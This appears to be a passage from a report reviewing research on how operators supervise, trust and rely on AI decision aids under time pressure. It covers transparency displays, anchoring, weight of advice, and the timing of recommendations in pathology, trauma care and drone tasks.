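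Some systems work too fast for anyone to catch an error in time. The committee calls supervising them on-the-loop control. The person can switch the system off or change how it behaves from then on, but isn't expected to stop individual mistakes.

### What a transparent display shows

Designers have tried to keep operators in the loop by showing them more of what the system is doing. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model for such displays in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014). The model adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to the operator's knowledge of the system, which they call an agent.

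| Level | What the display shows | In the drone search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals, current actions and plans | The drone is searching the northern sector and will turn back in about seven minutes |
| 2 | Reasons, and the constraints on the plan | Two emergency calls came from the north; the return flight assumes calm air, from an hour-old forecast |
| 3 | Predicted results and uncertainty | The drone should get home on its remaining charge; confidence is low because the forecast is old |

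How much each level helps depends on what the operator already knows. An operator who has worked out the three-minute limit needs only the first level to see that the planned turn is too late. The second level shows what to correct. The third is most useful to an operator who has not been thinking about the wind, because low confidence gives them a reason to consider it.

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the model with people who commanded a mixed group of uninhabited vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first and second choice of plan. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong in three of the eight missions at each level because of outside information, such as new intelligence or the commander's intent.

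According to figures the National Academies committee quotes, adding the agent's reasoning to the basic display raised correct use of the agent by 11% and correct rejection of its advice by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty raised correct use by a further 2% and correct rejection by 14%. Participants did not take longer to respond or show a higher workload.

These results were encouraging for 2016, but the gains were modest in absolute terms. Participants had only three wrong recommendations to reject in each block of eight, so if the figures are percentage points, the uncertainty display led to about two extra correct rejections for every five people. The agent was also wrong far more often than any supervisor would tolerate in real use, which gave participants a strong reason to study the display. The automation conundrum suggests that they would have looked at it less if the agent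 had failed only once a month.

Later work has not settled whether transparency adds to workload. The committee found several studies in which reported workload stayed the same as displays became more transparent. In another study, by Kunze and colleagues (2019), information about uncertainty raised it. Other experiments suggested that too much information can do harm, depending partly on the operator's personality.

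The evidence on displaying uncertainty is similarly divided. Kunze and colleagues found that it improved both trust and how well people performed when they took over from the system. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which greater transparency raised operators' trust up to a point, but adding uncertainty did not raise it further. Uncertainty displays can also affect decision time. The committee cites a 1990 experiment in which people took longer to decide when a system attached high confidence to its recommendations, and a 1994 experiment in which decision time depended on how the display showed confidence.

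The 2024 uninhabited-vehicle experiment in which confidence information brought no overall benefit suggests one reason for the disagreement. When the aid's confidence rating was lower, participants rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its correct advice and decided more slowly. A rating of this kind can change how willing people are to follow a system without helping them tell its good advice from its bad.

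*The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance* (Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, 2023), a meta-analysis of ten studies, did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. Some forms of transparency may help while others do not, since researchers have used the term for very different on-screen information.

The least favourable recent result comes from *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), in which 24 US Army aviators completed four sessions of a computer test with several simultaneous tasks. An automated system took over part of the work according to a model of each pilot's workload. The display showed the state of the automation and the reasons for its actions in only half of the sessions.

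Pilots' workload rose with the transparent display, although Vogl and colleagues had expected it to fall. Pilots also became less efficient at managing the tasks and monitoring the system, and they scored better on comprehension and projection with the opaque display. The study had only 24 participants and used a computer test rather than a helicopter, but the participants were at least the kind of operators such displays are designed for. The report recommends an opaque display by default, with transparency available on demand or in selected phases of a mission.

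Operators may not make good use of transparency on demand. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, found that people used an automated aid more accurately when it was more transparent, but were no more accurate when they chose the level of transparency than when it was fixed. Offering the choice may still be worthwhile if it spares a busy operator some reading. But it also gives the operator one more decision to make, and someone who is out of the loop may not realise that they need to look.

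### When awareness of the system costs attention to the task

The pilots' results raise the possibility that people can learn more about a system and do worse at their own job. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) measured both people's understanding of a system and their performance in the video game *Minecraft*. A person and a software robot worked together on a four-level house of 89 pieces, to be finished as fast as possible. The robot could gather wood and stone and make tools, but only the person could build. They shared materials through a chest and could not talk, though the person could always see the game from the robot's viewpoint.

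The robot chose its actions with two small decision trees, which are branching sets of yes-or-no tests. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that result to choose the robot's next action. The second tree changed as work on the house progressed. Participants saw either no explanation, a short status line such as "Chop Birch Wood", or the full trees with the active branches highlighted.

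In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each kind of display. Every two minutes the game stopped for SAGAT questions, three for each level of awareness. The explanations made no significant difference to perception, probably because the view from the robot's position already provided that information. Both kinds of explanation improved comprehension, the trees more than the status line. Only the trees significantly improved people's predictions of the robot's behaviour compared with no explanation.

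The trees gave people the most awareness but did not produce the fastest teams. In the second experiment, 30 people built the house themselves, first alone and then with the robot under each display. Paleja and colleagues used the solo times to divide them into 17 experts and 13 novices, though all of them had played the game for at least 20 hours. The novices finished faster with the status line than with no explanation. The trees gave them no such advantage, and they were significantly slower with the trees than with the status line. The experts were slower with explanations than without, and did worse still when the display showed what the robot inferred about their actions as well as what it had chosen to do.

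Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already had a good enough idea of what a helpful robot would do. They got little they needed from the display, and reading it took their attention away from building. Novices had more to learn, and they could get something useful from a few words with little effort. The trees contained more information, but novices had to work to extract it.

The participants did not seem to notice this drawback. Both novices and experts rated the robot with the trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations, although both versions ran the same program. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen to show the trees, even though they did not help anyone build faster.

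The attention explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. The people in the first study only watched the game, so they could give the trees their full attention. Paleja and colleagues did not measure awareness in the second study because they thought stopping the game for questions would disturb the teamwork. Nobody knows how much the builders learned from the trees. The groups were small, and the division into experts and novices came from the data.

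The robot was also reliably helpful, which limits how far the result generalizes. Keeping track of a system takes attention all the time, but it helps mostly when the system is about to do something wrong. The *Minecraft* experiment captured this demand on attention but gave participants little chance to benefit from being aware of the robot. Mercado and colleagues used an agent that was wrong in three missions out of eight, and their participants' main job was to judge its advice. This difference may explain much of the disagreement between transparency studies, although no experiment has yet tested this by varying both the system's failure rate and the operator's other work.

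For the drone operator, the simplest useful display might be the line "turning back in 7 minutes". It takes a second to read, and an operator who knows the limit is three minutes will see at once that something is wrong. The full reasoning can stay one key press away until the operator needs to find out why.

### Sharing awareness across the team

Most emergencies involve more than one person, and not everyone needs the same information. Endsley defines team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness their responsibilities require. Shared situation awareness covers only what several members all need to know. For example, a rescue helicopter's pilot and the drone operator both need to know where the drones are and how high they are flying, but the pilot does not need to track the drones' battery levels.

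Information has to reach the team members who need it. If the helicopter pilot has felt the wind strengthen but the drone operator has not heard about it, the team is poorly placed to save the drone. The National Academies committee recommends displays that let one member see another's picture of the situation when necessary, with filters to hide the extra information. In Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis, SAGAT measures of shared awareness predicted how well human teams performed.

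Sharing an understanding of the situation is harder with an AI system, because the system and its human teammates take in different data and interpret them differently. The committee thinks that such systems may need a model of the operator's state, such as whether the operator is overloaded, and a record of their own limits, so that they can call for help in time. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, extend Endsley's team model to AI agents and stress that roles must be clear but able to change with the situation. They offer a framework for research and do not test whether such teams do better.

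Information also has to flow from the operator to the system. Even a perfect display of the planner's reasoning will not save the drone if the operator cannot quickly enter the real wind or order the turn. The operator and the system can also both be wrong even when they agree, as the Patriot case showed.

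## How pressure changes trust and reliance

An operator who can see what a system is doing still has to decide whether to rely on it. Trust influences that decision but does not determine it. For example, a pilot may trust a navigation system and still check it because the procedure requires a check. Self-confidence also matters. *Stuck on Suggestions* summarises a 1992 study by John Lee and Neville Moray as showing that people are more likely to follow automation when they trust it more than their own judgement. An emergency could therefore increase reliance by shaking the operator's self-confidence, even if the operator does not trust the system any more than before.

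### Three routes to trust

In Lee and See's 2004 model, people come to trust a system by reasoning about how it works (the analytic route), matching it to a pattern they already know (the analogic route) or going by how it makes them feel (the affective route).

A dispatcher might use all three with a system that monitors calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Reasoning analytically, the dispatcher gives its advice less weight on a noisy line, because the system depends on hearing the patient breathe. By analogy, the dispatcher trusts it more because it uses the terms an experienced colleague would use. (DARPA's In the Moment programme explored a related idea, that people might delegate decisions to a system whose priorities resemble those of humans they trust.) Emotion plays a part when the caller is screaming and a calm, definite answer on the screen is a relief, whether or not it is right.

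If the system is right on 95% of clear calls but only 60% of noisy ones, a dispatcher with calibrated trust will trust it less on noisy calls. In this example, only the analytic route gives them a reason to do so.

Explanations of a system's reasoning support the analytic route, which pressure is most likely to close because the other two routes need hardly any time or working memory. This is an inference from the model and from the effects of stress on thinking, since few experiments on time pressure have measured which route people were using. An explanation that the dispatcher has no time to follow still appears on the screen and can look competent. The National Academies committee cites studies in which explanations risked causing over-reliance even when they contained no substantive new information.

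The quick routes can still lead to well-calibrated trust if somebody has done the analysis earlier. A dispatcher who has practised with noisy calls can learn the pattern "bad line, check it yourself" and recognise it in a second. The Patriot crews had little practice of that kind.

### What a team's accuracy can hide

Suppose that an operator and an AI system each judge the same 100 cases, choosing between two answers. Both are right in 65 cases, only the AI in 20, only the operator in 10, and neither in 5. Alone, the AI would score 85% and the operator 75%. They disagree in 30 cases, and the team's result depends on what the operator does with those. Let r1 be the share of the 20 cases in which the operator follows the AI's correct advice, and r2 the share of the 10 in which the operator overrides its wrong advice. Then

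team accuracy = (65 + 20·r1 + 10·r2) / 100

The table gives three invented operators.

| Operator | r1 | r2 | Team accuracy | Good advice refused | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.7 | 0.7 | 86% | 6 | 3 |
| Rushed, leaning on the AI | 0.9 | 0.2 | 85% | 2 | 8 |
| Rushed, holding to their own view | 0.3 | 0.9 | 80% | 14 | 1 |

When the calm operator starts to rush and lean on the AI, accuracy falls by one point, which is probably too little to detect in a trial of ordinary size. But the number of AI errors that the operator could have caught but missed rises from 3 to 8. The team is now exactly as accurate as the AI alone, so on average the operator adds nothing.

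The operator who leans on the AI has also nearly stopped telling good advice from bad. When the calm operator and the AI disagree, the operator follows the AI 70% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. The operator who leans on the AI follows it 90% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. Calibration depends on the gap between these two rates, which has shrunk from 40 points to 10.

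Which kind of rushing is worse depends on how much harm each error does. If following bad advice does three times as much harm as refusing good advice, the avoidable harm is 15 units for the calm operator, 26 for the rushed operator who leans on the AI and 17 for the rushed operator who holds to their own view. If refusing good advice is three times as harmful, the figures are 21, 14 and 43, so leaning on the AI does the least harm. A crew deciding whether to fire may therefore need to hold to its own view when rushed, while a dispatcher deciding whether to send an ambulance may need to lean on the AI.

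The example assumes that pressure does not impair the operator's own judgement. If time pressure makes operators worse at the task while the AI performs as well as before, they should rely on it more.

### How far people move towards advice

Many judgements are estimates, not choices between two answers, and then an operator can follow advice part of the way. Researchers express how far with the weight of advice:

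weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, then sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

*Stuck on Suggestions* used a version of this measure with 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The average weight of advice rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase.

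The study's version of the measure always lies between 0 and 1 because it ignores direction. Someone who moves from 20% to 10% after seeing advice of 40% scores 0.25, even though they moved away from the advice. A separate regression that accounts for direction gave similar results. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the participant's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a similar rise, from 0.49 to 0.55, but apparently from the same experiment, so it does not count as a replication. It also reports that people's confidence in their answers was almost the same without the countdown (3.65 out of 5) as with it (3.63).

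A weight of 0.54 is not alarming in itself, because moving about halfway toward advice is generally sensible when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. People on average move only about 30% of the way. The pathology staff also had good reason to want help. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, their average errors were 11.7 and 12.2 points.

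A sample needs 25% tumour cells for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, or about 7%, a participant whose estimate had been on the correct side of this threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29, a participant followed it from the wrong side to the correct one. So at this threshold the AI misled people somewhat more often than it corrected them, even though it improved their estimates on average. It misled them equally often with and without time pressure, 19 times in each condition. The errors in those cases were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 points against 19.4, but they varied widely, and 19 cases per condition are too few to make the difference reliable.

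A ten-second countdown on each image is also unlike the usual pressure in a pathology laboratory, which comes from the number of samples waiting. The interface explained the AI's estimate with example images, which may have encouraged people to rely on the estimate.

### Holding to whatever came first

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer available and adjust too little. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people given more time would anchor less on an AI's answer. Its 47 participants, recruited online, predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. They practised on 15 students and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students, with the AI's prediction shown from the start and 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each.

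In eight of those cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, choosing cases of moderate difficulty so that participants would know enough to catch the error. People rejected these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time regardless of the time limit. Extra time seems to have helped people object when they had grounds to, without making them disagree more in general. The effect is uncertain, at about one percentage point per extra second with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8.

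Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) got what looks like the opposite result in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. Their participants answered on their own before seeing the AI's suggestion, and they followed the AI more when they had longer to make the final decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* reconciles the two experiments by suggesting that time pressure anchors people on whichever came first, the AI's advice or their own judgement.

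Rastogi and colleagues offer a formula that can describe both cases. It gives the odds a person assigns to one answer over the other:

odds = (evidence)^α × (advice)^β × (prior belief)^γ

The ratio in each bracket measures how strongly that item favours one answer. Someone who weighs everything properly has all three exponents equal to 1. Someone who anchors on the AI has β above 1, and someone who clings to an earlier belief has γ above 1.

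Suppose the student's record favours "fail" by 4 to 1, the AI's prediction favours "pass" by 3 to 1, and the person has no prior belief. The odds of "fail" are 4/3, so the person correctly overrides the AI. If hurry raises β to 1.5, the AI's prediction counts as about 5.2 to 1, the odds of "fail" drop to 0.77, and the person follows the AI. Now suppose the person has already settled on "fail" at odds of 2 to 1 before seeing the same prediction. The odds of "fail" are then 2/3, so the person should switch to "pass". If hurry raises γ to 2, their first opinion counts as 4 to 1 and they stay with "fail". Hurry therefore causes over-reliance in the first case and under-reliance in the second.

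A weakness of this account is that it relies on comparing separate experiments. Cao and colleagues used counting and spatial puzzles instead of student records, and none of the participants in either study were experts. The pathology result fits the account, since the AI's estimate was on the screen while people judged the image. But in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, reliance on wrong advice rose slightly under time pressure even when people saw the advice after giving their own answers.

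### Deadlines combined with explanations

A larger experiment also fits poorly with the anchoring account. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People score about 55% on this task, barely better than chance. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's and then answered again. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right exactly half the time.

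Participants worked under three kinds of pressure in turn. In one condition, they earned 50 cents for each correct answer. In another, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. In the third, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. One group saw only the AI's answer, and another saw it with the influential words highlighted. A third group saw the answer with a paragraph ChatGPT had written to justify it, though ChatGPT could have justified the opposite answer just as readily.

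Haduong and Smith measured r1 and r2, the two shares from the worked example. Without a time limit or the threat of losing money, written explanations raised both. Under the time limit, both fell sharply in the group with written explanations and also fell in the group with highlighting. People with these explanations were more likely to give up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one (a lower r2), and apparently less likely to accept its help when they needed it (a lower r1). If hurry had simply anchored them on their own first answers, r2 should have risen. Across the experiment as a whole, the statistical model supports only the fall in r2, so the fall in r1 is less certain.

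The time limit gave most people enough time, but they rushed anyway. They spent about 30 seconds on a review without a timer and about 20 when they could see a clock. One participant wrote that in the timed cases they had just gone along with the AI, whereas in the others they had looked for typing errors and missing punctuation. A visible countdown may therefore do harm even when the deadline leaves enough time.

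The threat of losing money made people slower instead. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, without consistent improvement. Taking more care does little good for people who don't know what to look for, so the result might be different with experts.

Trust and reliance also differed in an odd way in this study. People who reported more trust in the AI were less likely to accept its corrections and more likely to resist its mistakes. A trust questionnaire would therefore have been a poor guide to what these people did. However, at least some of the trust questions came after the task, so this result is a weak basis for broader conclusions.

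### Decisions in a few seconds

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) tested people under a real time limit. Seventeen people wearing virtual-reality headsets watched a dim landscape from a simulated drone and had 2.5 seconds to classify each object as a target or not. A marker over the object turned red or blue to show the AI's classification. One version of the AI responded immediately and was 78% accurate, while the other took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was 90% accurate.

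People scored 87.1% with the fast version of the AI and 90.3% with the slow one when its advice was right, and 50.2% and 61.1% when it was wrong. Baker and colleagues describe the response to the fast AI as "blind compliance", which is too strong, because someone who blindly followed wrong advice in a choice between two answers would score zero.

Speed and accuracy changed together in this experiment, so the cause is hard to isolate. Still, people had more reason to follow the slow AI because it was more reliable, yet they were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. The delay may have given them time to form their own view. Another possibility is that some had pressed the button before the advice appeared.

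The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp and trained a program to tell from it whether the person was looking at a target. When the fast AI was wrong, the program was right 70.1% of the time, well above the operators' own accuracy. This suggests that some people's brains had registered the object correctly before they followed the AI. In simulated eight-person teams, combining the brain signals with the button presses raised accuracy from 74.2% to 81.8% when the fast AI was wrong.

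Those teams were simulated by combining the answers of people who had worked alone. The method also selected, for each person, the response times and part of the session in which the signals were easiest to tell apart, which may make its results look better than they are. The paper describes the workload as fixed in one place and as alternating between low and high in another. It does make the useful point that colleagues who share one fast and misleading system tend to make the same mistake at the same moment, so adding people corrects fewer errors than it should.

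In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 Belgian military cadets and officers to decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes, with 4 or 15 seconds for each decision and with or without AI advice. The paper describes no rating of trust, which the researchers inferred from what participants did. Participants did rate their sense of responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. It averaged 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and was slightly lower with 4 seconds than with 15, at 71 against 73. The researchers had expected time pressure to make people rely on the AI and so change their decisions, but the only significant effect on decisions that they report came from the type of scenario.

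### Following a robot through the smoke

Paul Robinette and colleagues moved from the screen-based tasks above to a smoke-filled corridor in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot first led each participant to a meeting room, and for some of them it took a wrong turn on the way. When an alarm later sounded, participants came out into artificial smoke and found the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the door they had come in by. All 26 followed it, including those who had seen it take a wrong turn a few minutes earlier.

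One objection is that volunteers for an experiment in a university building may not have believed the fire was real. If they suspected a test, they could reasonably guess that the researchers wanted them to follow the robot, and assume that nobody would let them come to harm. The robot's advice also wasn't plainly bad, since the route led to an exit. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture partly blocking the doorway, and some people still went in or waited beside the robot. That weakens the objection about the route but doesn't address whether people believed in the fire.

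The study also did not compare the emergency with a calm evacuation, so it cannot show how much of the obedience was due to stress. The robot carried a sign identifying it as an emergency guide, and people may have trusted it by analogy with a fire warden. Seeing it take one wrong turn evidently did little to weaken their trust.

### Refusing good advice

In "Humans and Automation" (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse. Disuse often begins well before an emergency. In January 1987, three coupled Conrail locomotives ran past a stop signal near Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and 16 people died. Investigators found that someone had taped over the whistle meant to alert the crew. Frequent false alarms give people a reason to silence an alarm, which then can't warn them of real danger.

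The pathology staff also often refused the AI's advice. Although the researchers were looking for over-reliance, they judged that participants seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own first assessments, whether or not the AI was right. Those with more experience gave the advice less weight, by about 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale from under 5 years to over 15. Experience may protect them against the AI's errors, but it may also lead them to reject some of its correct advice. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who disagreed with a correct AI refused to switch more than half the time.

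Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people reject a system's advice more or less often. Salatino and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Monica Tatasciore and Shayne Loft in which people assigning uninhabited vehicles to missions caught fewer of the system's errors with 12 seconds per decision than with 25. They also describe a luggage-screening study by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey (2022), which allowed 4.5 or 9 seconds for each X-ray image, and emphasize how many incorrect recommendations people accepted. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites the same study as evidence that people rely on automation less when time is short. Both descriptions could be accurate, because people can reject more advice overall and still accept much of the incorrect advice.

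Attempts to reduce over-reliance can also cause disuse. One common method delays the AI's recommendation or makes people commit to a provisional answer before they see it. According to research reviewed in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, this can make people less likely to accept the advice, whether or not it is correct. In the worked example, this means that r2 rises and r1 falls. With that example's numbers, each 0.1 increase in r2 saves one case in a hundred and each 0.1 decrease in r1 loses two, so the method would improve the team's results only if it raised r2 by more than twice as much as it lowered r1.

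## Choosing what help to give, and when

Delaying a recommendation is only one way to change the help an operator gets. Suppose a trauma team is treating a child after a car accident. The team's leader is listening to reports and has a minute or two to decide whether the child needs a blood transfusion. A system that receives the same reports could sound an alert when the child's blood pressure falls, or organise the findings on a screen with the abnormal ones marked. It could recommend a transfusion before or after the leader has formed a view. It could also order the blood itself unless the leader cancels within 20 seconds.

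| Form of help | What the operator has to do | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notice it, find the cause and choose a response | False alarms teach people to ignore it, and several alerts at once compete for attention |
| Organised information | Draw the conclusion | It stresses the wrong finding or omits what nobody has measured yet |
| Recommendation before the operator's own judgement | Check it against the evidence | The operator accepts a wrong answer unchecked |
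| Recommendation after the operator's own judgement | Decide, then reopen the decision | It comes too late, or the operator keeps a wrong first answer |
| Action unless vetoed | Watch the system and stop it in time | The operator misses the error or has no time to object |

If the leader is too busy to respond to an alert or a recommendation, nothing happens. Under a veto arrangement, the blood is on its way. Let p be the probability that the action is right, M the harm of failing to act when action is needed, and W the harm of acting when it isn't. When the operator does not respond, acting does less harm on average than waiting if

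p > W / (W + M)

If a missed transfusion does four times as much harm as an unnecessary one, the system should act whenever the probability that the patient needs a transfusion is above 20%. If acting wrongly does four times as much harm as wrongly failing to act, as it might with a weapon, the probability that action is needed has to be above 80%.

The formula depends on an accurate estimate of p. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues describe Cognitive Shadow, a system that produces its own estimate. One model learns from experts' decisions how to rate the threat from ships, and a second predicts how likely each rating is to be right. The system can act alone when that likelihood is above a set threshold and has less autonomy below it. An estimate learned from past cases may be least reliable in unfamiliar ones, where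 the operator most needs a warning.

### An experiment with trauma doctors

Mastrianni and colleagues, in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, compared organised information with and without recommendations. They first asked physicians at a children's hospital in Washington what they would want from a system during a resuscitation. Of the 19 who replied, 17 wanted recommendations and 15 wanted the patient's probability of needing treatment. Only three wanted to know how well the system performed.

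Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and other senior providers from six American health systems then took part in an online experiment. Each worked through 12 cases based on real resuscitations of injured children, which the researchers chose for their difficulty. A voice recording, 91 seconds long on average, gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. Participants had until 30 seconds after the recording ended, shown by an on-screen countdown clock, to decide which interventions the child needed. The analysis covered two of these interventions, blood transfusion and neurosurgery.

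Participants had no support in three cases. In three more, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them, marked the abnormal ones and showed how the vital signs were changing. In the other six, the same display added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each intervention once the recording had ended. The display did not use a working AI. The researchers set the recommendations so that each participant received nine right and three wrong, and told participants only that the system could make mistakes. They excluded one person with technical problems, which left 816 decisions by 34 people.

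| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendations, against no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Information alone, against no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | 0.33 |
| Information and recommendations, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 | 0.15 |

Without support, participants were right about 56% of the time. With information and recommendations, 64% of their final answers were right when given while the recording was still playing, and 68% when given afterwards. Neither kind of support made them significantly slower. But the experiment does not establish that the recommendations caused the improvement, because the two kinds of support did not differ significantly.

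The timing of the answers is another reason for caution. The two displays were identical until the recording ended, yet the final answers people gave before then were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in those with information alone. Some of this gap arises because recommendations led people to correct early mistakes, and their corrected answers counted as late. Chance may account for much of the rest.

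Participants often decided before a recommendation was available. In about half of all decisions, they chose an answer after hearing the ambulance report and first vital signs but before the examination findings. In 134 of the 408 decisions where a recommendation was due, they answered and moved to the next case before it appeared.

The doctors who did see a recommendation seldom changed their minds. When a correct recommendation contradicted a wrong answer they had already given, they switched in 15 cases and kept their answer in 51. When a wrong recommendation contradicted a right answer, they switched in two cases and kept their answer in 29. They resembled the invented operator in the earlier worked example who sticks to their own view under pressure. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have been right 75% of the time, more often than they were, but they had no way of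 knowing that.

### When to speak, and to whom

Mastrianni and colleagues identified two practical barriers from these results, and the first is timing. A radiology system can finish its analysis before the doctor opens the image, but in a resuscitation the system receives the findings at the same time as the team, or later. An early recommendation can still change what the team prepares for, but it is based on less information. A later recommendation is more likely to be correct, but less likely to affect what the team does.

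They suggest that a system could instead help the leader decide whether to wait. It might estimate how likely a brain scan is to change the recommendation, how long the scan would take, and how the patient's condition might change in the meantime. A display could also mark what the team has not yet measured, which their own display did not do. They tested neither idea.

The other barrier is that people disagree about whether they want recommendations at all. Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and twelve said they had ignored them. One emergency physician valued being made to stop and think, even when the AI was wrong. A surgeon found it "discomfiting" to be contradicted by a system without knowing whose judgement it had learned from. Recommendations could also divide the teams they were meant to bring together. Others feared that overriding one would make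 colleagues distrust them or count against them in court, and one trainee thought junior doctors would find it harder to object.

Participants worried less about the organised information. One trainee thought it should be "pretty objective", but another pointed out that it could emphasise the wrong finding. People may examine a summary less critically than a recommendation because it does not look like advice, even though it can influence them just as much.

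The experiment left out much of what makes a resuscitation hard. Participants worked alone, with no team to direct, and could not examine the child or order a scan. The researchers put the wrong recommendations in borderline cases to make them look realistic, but a real system might also make mistakes that no doctor would expect. All the hospitals were top-level trauma centres, so the results may not apply to small rural hospitals. For neurosurgery, the "right" answer was whatever the child had received, which may not always have been the best treatment.

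### Advice before or after the operator decides

An earlier experiment varied the timing. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop and colleagues asked people recruited online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored one mark and a correct but inferior one scored half. The AI's advice averaged 0.7 marks and came with a reason that participants could check against the rules.

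In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Some received no advice, some saw advice with the question, and some saw it only after answering and could then change their answer. Others got a random mixture of these. Half of the groups worked with two clocks on the screen, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per patient.

| Help | Time per patient, no clocks | Time per patient, with clocks | Average mark, with clocks | Flawed advice followed, with clocks |
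|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 s | 44 s | 0.51 | – |
| Advice first | 76 s | 41 s | 0.74 | 59% |
| Advice after answering | 79 s | 55 s | 0.76 | 44% |
| Random mixture | 76 s | 54 s | 0.73 | 44% |

Without the clocks, the timing of advice made no significant difference to speed or accuracy. When the clocks were running, people who saw the advice first were considerably faster than those who saw it later, and about as accurate. They were probably faster because checking one suggested medicine takes less time than searching for an answer, and people who answered first had to search and then consider the advice. People who saw the advice first also accepted more flawed advice when the clocks were running (59%, against 41% without them). They were still about as accurate as the others because the AI was much better than a hurried person working alone.

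At these speeds, someone who sees the advice first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn about 22 marks. Someone who sees it afterwards would treat about 22 and earn about 17. But the faster person would lose more marks, about 7.6 compared with 5.2. Showing the advice first is therefore attractive when many people are waiting and mistakes are easy to correct, but less so when a wrong prescription could kill someone.

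Some systems make people answer before they see the advice, which researchers call cognitive forcing. Users tend to find such systems less useful, according to research that Mastrianni and colleagues review, and ophthalmologists in one study objected to the extra steps. The trauma doctors did not need forcing, since they usually answered first anyway. The harder problem in designing for experts like them may be showing them useful advice before they commit to an answer.

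Swaroop and colleagues also compared participants who followed flawed advice more often with those who followed it less often, a tendency that stayed fairly stable through the session. On hard questions under time pressure, the first group scored 55% when they saw advice immediately and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The second group scored about the same either way and was faster when they saw advice immediately. A system could therefore show advice immediately on easy questions and hold it back on hard ones from people who tend to accept too much of it.

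This is promising, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of people who received the timings at random, so nobody used a system that adapted to them. Personality questionnaires did not reliably predict who would over-rely, so a system would have to learn this from behaviour, and it would also have to know which questions were hard. In a smaller first experiment, people under time pressure scored lower with the random mixture of timings than with either fixed timing. This suggests that changing the form of help may itself lower scores, though the main experiment did not repeat the result.

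### Systems that sense the operator's state

To adapt its help to the moment, an AI system needs information about the operator. Holder, Huang and colleagues argue in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* that people and AI systems each need to understand the other's state and anticipate what it means for the task. They note that far fewer studies have examined how information flows from the person to the machine than the reverse. Human teammates are still better than AI systems at recognising, without being asked, when someone needs information.

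Sensors worn on the body are one way to narrow that gap. A system measures the operator's heart rate, eye movements or brain activity, infers a state such as overload and adjusts its help. It then measures again to see whether the state has changed. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loop of this kind for adjusting explanations.

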